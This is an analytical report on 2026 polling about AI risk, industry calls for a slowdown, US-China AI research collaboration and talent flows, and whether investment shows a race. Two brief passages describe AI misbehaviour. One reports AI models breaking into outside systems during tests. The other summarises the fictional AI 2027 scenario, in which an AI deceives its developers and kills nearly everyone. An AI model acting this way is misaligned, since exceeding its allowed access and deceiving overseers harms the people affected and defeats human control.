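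Quinnipiac also asked in September 2026, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Roser reasonably concludes that most Americans believe there is such a risk, but the wording "could potentially" includes remote possibilities, and someone can be concerned about an event they think very unlikely. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents acting on their own.

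Support for stopping AI development varies even more with the wording. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what American AI companies should do, 30% of respondents chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% chose slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from the same month, also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, had reported that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or ever. That figure comes from Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which surveyed 2,000 adults by text message and through an online panel. The question was about a future technology and combined a conditional ban with a permanent one.

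People might answer differently if they thought that slowing down would mean losing a race. Two polls tested something close to this, and their results give the White House little basis for claiming that voters are demanding a race. According to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026), 81% told Quinnipiac that safety mattered more than staying at the forefront of AI innovation, and 14% said the reverse. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten people in the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half thought the same about competing with China.

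Voters in both parties are worried about AI, but it is unclear how far apart they are. In Pew's June survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited, a gap of 7 points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a 22-point gap in September, when 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (YouGov, 2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious that same month. Trump was resisting curbs on AI in September and may have swayed his supporters, but the only evidence for this is the timing, and the three polls asked different questions.

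### Opinion in other countries

Americans' views of AI are not typical. In 2026 the polling company Ipsos asked people in 32 countries whether products and services that use AI made them nervous, and whether they made them excited. On average, 50% were nervous and 51% were excited (people could agree with both statements). Excitement was more common in Asia and Latin America, and nervousness was more common in Europe and North America. In Britain, 62% were nervous and 29% were excited, and the share who were excited had fallen 8 points in a year, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve*.

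Optimism and nervousness about AI can grow together. Stanford HAI reports that the global share of survey respondents who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, while the share who were nervous about them rose to 52%.

Two surveys of 37 countries, released within a week of each other in September 2026, led to almost opposite headlines. According to *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026), Gallup found that more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones in 34 countries. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports widespread pessimism in Pew's survey, which asked about jobs. The findings can both be right, since someone may enjoy using a chatbot and still expect employers to hire fewer people because of it. Pew found concern especially common in rich countries,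 and Gallup found the same in the West.

Chinese respondents are among the most enthusiastic about AI in Ipsos's surveys. Ipsos interviews people online, so its Chinese sample is more urban and better educated than the population, and some respondents may hesitate to criticise a technology their government promotes. Even so, there is little sign that China's leaders face the public pressure to slow down that is growing in the United States.

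### What has driven the debate

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI the year before, published "AI 2027" with four co-authors. It is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company whose AI learns to do AI research and so speeds up its own improvement. China steals a copy of the AI, and the Americans then find signs that their own version is deceiving them. In one of the story's two endings, the company slows down to fix the problem. In the other, it keeps going because China is close behind, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone.

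AI 2027 was meant as a warning about racing. US vice-president JD Vance said in a May 2025 interview that he had read it. Asked whether the United States would pause AI development if it became dangerous, he said he did not know, because China might not pause too.

In September, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made a more direct call for a halt in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. They argued that any superintelligence built with current methods would cause human extinction, and that governments should ban its development by treaty. Even a bestseller reaches only a small fraction of adults, so the book probably influenced journalists and politicians more than it influenced poll results.

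On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe and "strong public buy-in". More than 100,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. All three had signed the one-sentence warning about extinction in 2023, but the ban would have required them to give up a stated goal.

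The evidence that worries about jobs moved public opinion is stronger, because Quinnipiac measured those worries twice. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%, according to Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?*. The share who feared for their own job rose from 21% to 30%. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that the share who expected AI to do them more harm than good rose by 11 points to 55% over the same period. The parallel rise suggests that fear of unemployment contributed, but that fear could also be a result of growing negativity about AI in general.

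In the summer of 2026, companies disclosed that AI models had broken into real systems during tests. Until then, people had mostly discussed AI escaping its developers' control in thought experiments. OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face's systems in July. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic described four incidents in which its Claude models had attacked outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google later confirmed similar cases.

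Timing is the only link between these incidents and the alarming polls of September. The same is true of the industry leaders' warnings that news reports connected to the polls. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), for example, said the finding that about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk came "in the wake of warnings from industry figures". Quinnipiac asked both before and after that summer whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and the share who said it would hardly changed, from 55% in March to 53% in September. YouGov, however, found concern about AI's risks rising quickly. Perhaps the break-ins made people more afraid for society without changing what they expected for themselves.

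AI's successes in mathematics came too late to explain most of these results. OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model on 6 October 2026, and of the American polls described here, only Ipsos's began after that date. Later that month, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems are for computers. In November, researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proofs matter more to the debate among specialists, because Legg's definition of full AGI requires, among other abilities, the ability to discover new mathematics.

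### Company leaders ask for a slower pace

In May 2025 Altman told a US Senate committee that it would be "disastrous" to make developers get government approval before releasing powerful AI. The administration and most of the industry were then arguing that rules would give China the lead. Two years earlier, Altman had himself proposed licensing such systems.

The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind were more open to slowing down, under certain conditions. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said that a somewhat slower pace would give society time to adapt, but that it would require coordination. Amodei agreed and named competition between the United States and China as the obstacle. If the United States stopped selling chips to China, he said, the contest would mainly be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident they could work something out.

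By mid-September 2026, leaders of frontier developers were calling for a slowdown so that government regulation could catch up, according to Ortutay and Sanders. Amodei argued for this in an essay on pacing the frontier of AI development. The Associated Press reported that he also asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss safety without fear of prosecution. Altman said safety work need not wait for a waiver. OpenAI had by then paused some of its training for two weeks, and it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before the end of the month. Trump opposed a slowdown because he thought China would gain an advantage.

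On 18 September a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the AI business that Musk's SpaceX gained by acquiring xAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors.

US antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce, because customers then get less for their money. It does not forbid a company to slow down by its own choice, even if its rivals are doing the same. The subscribers therefore need evidence of an agreement, and several executives expressing similar views in public is weak evidence of one. OpenAI also released GPT-6.2 Astra two months later, which a company that had agreed to slow down would be unlikely to do.

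The lawsuit does show why Amodei wanted a waiver. Good intentions are a poor defence if competitors agree to hold back. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, even though the society argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings. A joint promise to delay powerful models for safety could run into the same objection, so a mutual slowdown needs legal protection more than other safety work does. Altman was right that much of that other work could go ahead, because companies take less of a risk when they share methods for testing models.

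In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' answers to a question about a waiver. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators on what companies may discuss. Such experts generally distrust exemptions because companies can use them to protect profits.

### Are the calls sincere?

Critics point out that asking for a slowdown is easy. Alphabet, meanwhile, expects its capital expenditure to more than double in 2026. Calling for regulation may even be profitable. In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was frightening the public to get rules that would burden smaller competitors. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

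Political donations are a better test than speeches because they show which laws someone will pay for. According to The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026), AI billionaires including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had spent tens of millions of dollars on the midterms to elect AI-friendly candidates and lobby for light regulation. This fits poorly with OpenAI's later call for common safety rules, though the money was Brockman's own and came before the summer's break-ins. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards, which is a real cost but a small one for a company that raised $30 billion the same month.

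The companies usually reply that nobody can slow down alone. A developer that paused for a year would lose customers and staff to its rivals, and someone else would still build the most advanced AI at about the same time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum described the same prisoner's dilemma between countries. The reply is convincing up to a point, but it also suits the companies, because it excuses any amount of speed. A company that meant it could publicly commit to specific limits that would take effect once its rivals accepted them too. OpenAI's proposal that every developer document a model's safety before continuing a large training run is a step in this direction.

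Rising spending is also weaker evidence of insincerity than it looks. Years ago, cloud companies ordered much of what they are now building, and customers will use the data centres to run existing models even if nobody trains a larger one.

The leaders say they would prefer to go more slowly but keep going because of their rivals. If they are sincere, these statements are among the better evidence of a company race, because the leaders are describing the response condition in their own case. If they are insincere, the statements are weak evidence of why the companies are hurrying. Sincerity probably varies between companies, and a leader's general wish to slow down probably differs from the decisions they make just after a rival releases a better model.

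### How public attention could affect a race

Public concern is partly a result of the race, so it is not independent evidence of one. People hear more about AI because companies keep releasing and advertising products, and Pew found awareness growing around the world. Attention would rise much the same if the companies were simply selling popular products.

Public attention can also intensify a race. In the press release for its September poll, Quinnipiac wrote in passing that "the U.S. and China race to develop AI systems", as if nobody disputed it. Vance's answer suggests that repeating this claim makes it harder for politicians to support a pause. But the polls give little evidence that ordinary Americans are pushing their government to go faster.

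Most of the 2026 polls suggest that public concern acts as a restraint on AI development, and this effect is strongest where people can see AI being built. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found 49% opposed to new ones in their area, including 31% strongly opposed. The difference may come from the wording, but even the lower figure is enough to complicate planning approval. Data centres became an issue in the midterm campaigns, and a company that cannot get permission to build has to slow down regardless of what its rivals do.

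Opposition to AI itself has had less effect on national policy. Labow reports that only 31% of adults approved of Trump's handling of AI, but 39% trusted neither party to do a good job, so unhappy voters had no obvious alternative. Matt Levendusky of the Annenberg Public Policy Center thinks either party could gain by persuading the public that it has the right approach. Until one of them tries, the government can keep going as fast as possible despite widespread concern. American voters also have no say over Chinese developers, which is Trump's argument against slowing down.

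## Research output and collaboration across borders, 2013 to 2025

Much AI research is still published openly, so anyone can count the papers. These records go back further than most investment figures and cover cooperation between countries as well as competition. American and Chinese researchers still write papers together and use each other's software, but their joint work has not kept pace with the field's growth.

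### The growth in AI papers

Researchers published about 102,000 English-language papers on AI in 2013 and about 258,000 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. AI now accounts for 41% of all computer science papers. Growth in AI papers slowed to 6.3% in 2024. Submissions to NeurIPS, the field's best-known conference, still rose 38% in 2025, to 21,575, according to the technology news site KrASIA.

Other databases give different totals. *The state of global AI research*, by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University, reports 1.2 million AI articles from 2017 to 2022. ETO's count grew by 121% over those years, while Stanford HAI's grew by 153% over eleven years.

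Neither group has a category for AGI. Stanford HAI's closest category is generative AI, which had about 34,000 papers in 2024, or 13% of the total, but many of those are about making images or adapting existing models. Searching for the phrase "artificial general intelligence" would not work well either, because neither the 2020 scaling paper nor the GPT-3 paper has it in the title, while philosophers and forecasters use it often. As with investment, figures for all of AI have to serve as a rough proxy.

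National shares are uncertain because Stanford HAI could not identify a country for 39% of the papers from 2024. The right-hand column of the table shows the shares recalculated without those papers.

| Share of AI papers, 2024 | All papers | Papers with a known country |
|---|---|---|
| China | 17.8% | 29% |
| Europe | 11.1% | 18% |
| India | 7.6% | 12% |
| United States | 7.3% | 12% |
| Rest of the world | 17.1% | 28% |
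| Unknown | 39.3% | |

The recalculated shares are accurate only if the missing papers come from the same mix of countries as the rest. The gaps can also distort trends. The American share of papers fell by three percentage points in 2024, but the unknown share jumped in the same year, probably because the database changed how it records authors. The American share of citations hardly moved, so missing data may explain some of the apparent decline in papers.

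*Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) reports an even larger share for China, nearly 36% in 2025, up from less than 5% in 2000. The combined share of the United States and the European Union fell from over 57% to less than 25% in the same period. Hung divides each paper among its authors' countries and uses only papers with a known affiliation, about half of those in the database.

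China's lead in quantity is well established, though its size is uncertain. The United States still leads among the most influential papers, but by a shrinking margin. American researchers contributed to 64 of the 100 most cited AI papers of 2021 and 46 of those of 2024, while the number with Chinese contributors rose from 33 to 41. China also received 74% of the AI patents granted in 2024, compared with 12% for the United States, but American patents account for more than half of all citations to AI patents since 2010.

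### Companies build the models and explain less

Papers have become a poorer guide to the most advanced AI, because companies now build nearly all of it. The research group Epoch AI lists notable models, chosen for advancing the state of the art, for historical importance or for being highly cited. Companies built 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, or 92%, and universities built only one without a partner. The United States produced 50 and China 30.

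Universities still write about two-thirds of AI papers, and companies have become less prominent in the published literature. Companies produced 19 of the 100 most cited papers of 2022 but only six of those of 2024, though the 2024 list may change because recent papers have had less time to collect citations. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examined 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences and found that collaboration with industry was shrinking in machine learning, the subfield closest to the work of the frontier developers. Companies remained heavily involved in other subfields, such as web search.

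Developers also now disclose less about their models. In 2020, about half of notable models came with open training code. In 2025, developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models and made it fully open for four. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped reporting parameter counts, training data size and training time for several of their largest models.

Secrecy is better evidence of rivalry than the number of papers, because companies choose it and sometimes give their reasons. OpenAI withheld the size and design of GPT-4 in March 2023, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. The Washington Post reported that Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI research, had told staff in February 2023 to publish only after the company had turned their work into products. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back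 some papers on generative AI for six months so that competitors could not use them.

These companies had become well known partly by publishing, and many scientists prefer to work where they can publish. Giving up publishing for the sake of a lead is therefore a sacrifice, which is one of the conditions for a race. But companies also keep secrets without racing anyone, as Coca-Cola does with its recipe. The change from openness to secrecy is stronger evidence than the secrecy itself, but developers have other reasons for it. Publishing a list of training data invites copyright lawsuits, and publishing a detailed method could help someone build a dangerous model.

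American developers adopted this secrecy mainly to keep an advantage over one another, and no government ordered it, so it is also evidence about companies rather than states. DeepSeek and several other Chinese developers, by contrast, have published detailed descriptions of their methods.

### Three ways to measure collaboration

Studies of joint research by the United States and China often seem to contradict each other because they measure different things. Suppose American researchers write 400 papers in one year and Chinese researchers write 100, including 20 joint papers. Some years later, they write 500 and 2,000, including 50 joint papers.

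| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| American papers | 400 | 500 |
| Chinese papers | 100 | 2,000 |
| Joint papers | 20 | 50 |
| Joint papers as a share of American papers | 5% | 10% |
| Joint papers as a share of Chinese papers | 20% | 2.5% |
| Intensity | 10% | 5% |
| Joint papers expected by chance | 10 | 60 |

Whether collaboration between American and Chinese researchers has grown depends on the measure. The number of joint papers has risen by 150%, and their share of American researchers' papers has doubled. Their share of Chinese researchers' papers has fallen to an eighth of its earlier level, because Chinese researchers now write so many papers without American partners.

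Intensity combines the two points of view by comparing joint papers with the output of both countries. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank specialising in defence, defines it as

I = C / √(R₁ × R₂)

where C is the number of joint papers and R₁ and R₂ are the two countries' total outputs. In the example, intensity is 20 / √(400 × 100), or 10%, in the earlier year and 50 / √(500 × 2,000), or 5%, in the later one. Taking the square root of the product stops the country with more papers from dominating the result. ASPI also gives a joint paper less weight if people from other countries helped to write it.

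Another method compares the number of joint papers with the number expected if countries chose their foreign partners at random. Suppose that American researchers have 200 foreign collaborations in the earlier year, and that China accounts for 5% of all international collaboration. Chance would produce about 10 joint American-Chinese papers, half the actual number of 20. If the American total later rises to 300 and China's share to 20%, chance would produce 60, more than the actual 50.

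Unlike intensity, the random comparison uses only international papers, so it does not fall merely because Chinese researchers write more papers with one another.

### What the studies found

In the most detailed study of AI alone, *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026) compared actual collaboration with random networks, using nearly two million AI papers published from 1990 to 2021. For each year, they generated random networks in which every country kept, on average, its actual number of partners and collaborations. They then measured how many standard deviations the actual number of joint papers was from the random average.

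The number of joint American and Chinese papers grew from 2000 to 2021, but it fell further below the number expected by chance. The two countries also cited each other less than expected. A gap measured in standard deviations can widen because there are more papers, even if the percentage shortfall stays the same. When Gallo and colleagues corrected for the variation built into their method, the divergence became stronger.

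The paper describes the result as polarisation and connects it to an AI race, but its findings suggest some caution. Most of the countries that publish the most AI research were drifting apart, including the leading producers within Europe, which are not in an arms race with one another. A country with a large research community may need the other large ones less. This could explain part of the gap between the United States and China, though probably not the later pressure on scientists.

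France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel moved closer to both the United States and China in research. Britain and Germany moved closer to the United States and away from China, while India, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and Poland moved closer to China and away from the United States. From 2017 to 2021 the United States worked with 46 countries significantly more than expected by chance, and China with 17, most of them neighbours or countries with which it has long had ties.

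Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 1.4 million AI publications and divided the period into four phases.

| Years | Phase |
|---|---|
| 2000–2009 | A network led by the West |
| 2010–2016 | The rise of China as another centre |
| 2017–2021 | Peak collaboration, despite political strain |
| 2022–2025 | "Strategic bifurcation" |

A peak in collaboration in 2017–2021 is compatible with a divergence that began around 2000, because collaboration can reach its highest level while still falling behind the level that chance would predict. Zhang and colleagues see the network splitting during four years that Gallo and colleagues do not cover, and they attribute much of the change to politics and industrial strategy. The sequence of phases cannot by itself establish a cause.

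ASPI's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* reported a sharper break in December 2025. It found that collaboration between the two countries peaked in 2019 and has since fallen, and that its intensity is drifting back towards the level of 2005. American scientists took part in nearly half of China's international collaborations in 2016 but only slightly more than a quarter by the time of the study, although the United States was still China's largest partner. The seven million papers it analysed cover 74 technologies, including nanomaterials and quantum technology, so the results do not describe AI in particular.

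The most recent figures for AI come from a single conference, NeurIPS. For WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI*, the journalist Will Knight used an AI coding program to search the author lists of NeurIPS papers for American and Chinese institutions. He reports the following results.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with authors in both countries | 134 | 141 |
| All papers | 4,497 | 5,290 |
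| Share | 3.0% | 2.7% |

The number rose while the share fell, as in the invented example, but both changes are too small to indicate a trend. Knight checked as many results by hand as he could, but a search of this kind can still miss institutions with unusual names. His count shows that joint work continued at the field's leading conference three years after the export controls of October 2022.

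### Why sources disagree about 2021

Estimates differ on whether the two countries' joint research fell in 2021. Nikkei Asia reported that analysts for the Japanese government found a 5% fall, the first in 28 years. ETO found that joint research kept growing, by about 3%.

The main difference is that the Japanese analysts counted papers in every field, while ETO counted only those on AI. Joint work in AI could easily grow while joint work in chemistry or medicine shrank. The two groups also used different databases.

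By ETO's count, AI research grew by an average of 17% a year between 2017 and 2022. If 2021 was a typical year, joint AI papers grew much more slowly than the field, and their share of it fell. This is consistent with Gallo and colleagues' finding that joint papers increased up to 2021 but fell further below the expected level. ASPI's peak in 2019 is also compatible with this, because most of the technologies ASPI covers are outside AI.

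### Politics or China's growing capacity

The obvious explanation for the decline is American policy, especially the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that the Justice Department began in 2018. According to ASPI, prosecutors mainly charged academics with failing to disclose ties to Chinese institutions when they applied for federal grants. Many of the best-known cases failed. In January 2022 prosecutors dropped all charges against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the department ended the programme a month later. Members of Congress have since tried to revive it.

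The campaign frightened many more people than were charged under it. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) cites a 2021 survey in which 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the US government. Some researchers told Sheehan and Zhuang that customs officers had confiscated and searched their electronic devices or those of people they knew. From 2018, Chinese students also faced long visa renewal delays and talk of a complete ban. Scientists in this position have good reason to avoid even legal joint projects with former colleagues in Beijing.

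ASPI thinks such policies are having an effect, and the timing is consistent with that. But the COVID-19 pandemic began just after the 2019 peak and closed China's borders for nearly three years. In late 2025, the number of daily flights between the two countries was still less than 30% of what it was before the pandemic. The export controls came too late to cause the downturn, and they restrict chips and equipment, not the writing of papers.

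China's own growth offers a different explanation for the falling share of its papers with foreign co-authors. Wagner (2026), in *The Securitization of Science*, examined Chinese publications in 27 subject categories from 2018 to 2025. Papers with only Chinese authors increased from about 464,000 to 1.08 million a year. Papers with foreign co-authors increased from about 140,000 to 230,000, but their share fell from 23% to 18%. In most cases, the share fell because domestic research grew faster, not because Chinese researchers withdrew from work abroad.

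Wagner also found that between 2018 and 2022 the international share fell in every field she could analyse, by 2.7 percentage points in engineering and 17.3 in psychology. Computer science, physics and materials science, which have military uses, were among the fields with the smallest declines. Collaboration should have fallen most in such subjects if security policy were the main cause. Wagner concludes that researchers put up with the extra trouble where the work was valuable enough, and let other partnerships lapse.

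This is a strong argument against attributing every decline to security policy, but the policies may still have contributed. Wagner counted China's partners in all countries, so new co-authors in Pakistan or Saudi Arabia, where ASPI found rapid growth, could hide a loss of American ones. She also did not estimate what would have happened without the policies. In a preliminary analysis of computer science papers, she found that authors in China were using fewer words associated with security, while authors elsewhere were using more. Scientists seem to have noticed the pressure and changed how they describe their work.

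Growth in domestic research also cannot explain the fall in the American share of China's foreign collaborations, because that share excludes papers with only Chinese authors. Growing research in other countries may explain some of the fall. American policy and the pandemic probably explain much of the rest, though no study cited here separates their effects.

Britain's experience suggests that governments have less control over collaboration than over its funding. The national grants agency spent £112 million on joint projects with China in 2016 and £400,000 in 2022, but ASPI found that British collaboration with China only levelled off from 2021. Scientists apparently found other money or worked together without a joint grant.

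Discouraging joint AI research probably hurts both China and the United States. AlShebli, Memon and colleagues found in *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* that joint papers have more influence than those each country produces without the other. Part of the difference may arise because successful scientists find foreign partners more easily. Still, a government that accepts this harm shows the same kind of rivalry as the United States did with its chip controls.

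### Where researchers work

Governments can influence where scientists live more directly than whom they write papers with. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, including an 80% drop in the last year.

The underlying data measure net flow, which is arrivals minus departures, so the figure would also fall if more people left. More researchers still moved to the United States than left it in 2025. The data also leave out AI talent in China, so they are weak evidence about movement between the two countries.

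A study of NeurIPS authors by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China, part of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is more useful here. They used career histories that researchers entered on the conference's submission website. The table's 2019 figures come from an earlier survey of 675 authors, reported by Sheehan and Zhuang, and the rest come from The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*.

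| Where NeurIPS authors worked | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 59% | 46.4% | 34.2% |
| China | 11% | 27.1% | 40.6% |

China's recent gain comes about equally from producing more researchers and from keeping more of them. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that 57% of the researchers in 2025 had taken their first degree in China, up from 46% in 2022. Of these graduates, 69% work in China, compared with 57% three years earlier, according to *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (凤凰网, 2026). If the proportion staying had not changed, graduates who stayed would have made up about 32% of the 2025 group instead of 39%.

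The study may exaggerate the American decline. Ma and Yang traced the full careers of only about 10,000 of the 25,677 authors. The study also counts only researchers who publish at NeurIPS. Google employed more of them than any other institution in 2022, but Peking University and Tsinghua University now rank first and second. When an American company stops publishing, its scientists disappear from the count even if they have not moved, and some of the most valuable researchers in the field work at companies that publish little.

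There has been no mass return to China. Sheehan and Zhuang followed up 100 researchers who had first degrees from China and were at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten were at Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. The sample is small and includes only people who were already established in the United States. The result suggests that the change has come mainly from younger researchers who never left China.

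A researcher who returns can matter a great deal. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten, founded Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models are among the best with open weights. But Chinese developers no longer depend on people with foreign training. More than half of the 356 authors on DeepSeek's seven main papers have never had an affiliation outside China, according to the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University.

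In The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026), Ma attributes the shift both to American visa rules, which discourage Chinese students, and to good jobs at home with companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. This makes it hard to treat the numbers as a measure of government policy, because a graduate might have stayed in China for a better job even if an American visa had been easy to get.

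The two governments' recruitment policies are more revealing. According to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), China has made hiring the world's best scientists a national priority and introduced a new visa and generous grants. It has had little success. For every 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States in 2025, only one researcher had moved from the United States to China. The Trump administration has made it harder for companies to hire foreigners and has proposed a fee of $103,265 for new H-1B visas, the usual permit for skilled workers.

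China's policy is what one would expect of a government competing for talent. The American policy is hard to reconcile with an all-out race, because a government that put speed first would want as many of these researchers as it could get. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* calls the contest over models "essentially a proxy competition for talent". American developers rely on people from China. The Economist found that 15% of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university.

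### Using each other's models

Researchers in each country also often use the other's open-weight models, and counts of joint papers don't capture this. At NeurIPS in 2025, Meta's Llama models played a key part in 106 papers with authors at Chinese institutions, according to WIRED. Alibaba's Qwen models appeared in 63 papers with authors at American institutions. Together these papers outnumber the 141 that researchers in the two countries wrote jointly, though some papers may be in more than one group.

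*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a wider range of papers. Researchers in the two countries, including those at companies, mention Chinese open models at similar rates, with a modest preference for models from their own country. Software developers in both countries also adopted each other's models at similar rates after release, but use kept growing for longer in China.

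American patents are an exception. Inventors often mention Llama, ChatGPT or Claude in them but almost never Qwen or DeepSeek. Jin and colleagues think companies use the Chinese models but leave them out of legal documents because of political risk and review by their lawyers. Companies might instead use them less in commercial products, and patents alone cannot show which explanation is right.

American restrictions may even have encouraged this sharing. Jin and colleagues counted how often developers copied software projects for language models to work on them. Copying rose much more among Chinese developers than among American ones around major American policy announcements, especially those about chips. Chinese researchers also focused relatively more on methods that need less computing power after the 2022 controls. The controls may not have been the cause, since other events happened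 at the same time, notably the release of ChatGPT. But the pattern is plausible, because a foreign government cannot easily take away a model that a developer has already downloaded.

Using shared models is a weaker form of cooperation than writing a paper together, because a company can use a rival's open model to catch up with that rival. Still, it shows that neither country has sealed off its research.

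The US government ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their computers shortly before an internet conference in Wuzhen, China, in November 2026, according to *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026), a report by the Chinese state media outlet People's Daily Online. By then, Microsoft was already offering DeepSeek's R1 model to its cloud customers.

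## Whether rising investment shows a race

Researchers can share papers and software while the companies and governments that fund them race each other. People who believe there is such a race usually cite rising investment. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta all increased their capital expenditure in both 2024 and 2025, possibly because each was responding to the others. Scholars of arms races have studied simultaneous increases in rivals' budgets for a century and still disagree about what they mean.

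### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives his model of two rival countries as

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

where x and y are the countries' levels of arms, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those levels change.

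The term ky means that the more arms the other country has, the faster this one adds to its own, and k measures how strongly it reacts. The term −ax slows the buildup because a country that already has many arms finds it harder to pay for more, an effect Richardson called fatigue. The constant g is a drive to arm that does not depend on the rival's arms, and Richardson thought of it as a grievance. The second equation has the same three parts for the other country.

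If neither country responds to the other (k and l are zero), each settles at the level where cost cancels its own drive, which is g/a for the first country. If they do respond, spending levels off when the costs outweigh the responses (ab > kl), but both countries' arms can grow exponentially when the responses outweigh the costs (kl > ab).

In the case of Google and Microsoft, x and y could be each company's annual spending on data centres. Then ky is what Google adds because Microsoft has spent more, and ax is how much shrinking cash and nervous shareholders hold Google back. The constant g covers the reasons Google would build even without competitors, such as waiting customers or the scaling laws. Only k and l make the contest a race, and nobody can observe them directly.

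Richardson tested his model on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914. Spending grew exponentially, which he took as support for the model. But as Smith explains, exponential growth can also come from pressures inside each country, such as an arms industry that wants orders, or from both countries responding to a third. Later researchers tried to estimate the model's equations from long series of military budgets and found limited evidence that the equations hold. India and Pakistan seemed to fit the model between 1962 and 1997, but the pattern broke down at about the time both became nuclear powers.

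A country's spending last year usually predicts its spending this year very well, which makes any effect of its rival's spending hard to detect. This is harder still for AI, because the data centre boom has lasted only about three years, while economists had 36 years of data for India and Pakistan.

A stated rule for responding to rivals is easier to interpret than a series of budgets. Before the First World War, Britain's policy was to have a fleet as large as the next two largest navies combined. The nearest equivalent in AI is Musk's advice in 2015 that OpenAI announce $1 billion in funding because of what Google and Facebook were spending.

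### Two causes, one pattern

Investment can rise in the same way whether firms are racing or responding separately to demand. Suppose that firms A and B each spend $10 billion in the first year, $15 billion in the second and $22.5 billion in the third. Each might be building enough to meet demand that grows by 50% a year, paying no attention to the other. Or each might be spending 1.5 times what its rival spent the year before. More years of the same growth would not show which explanation is correct.

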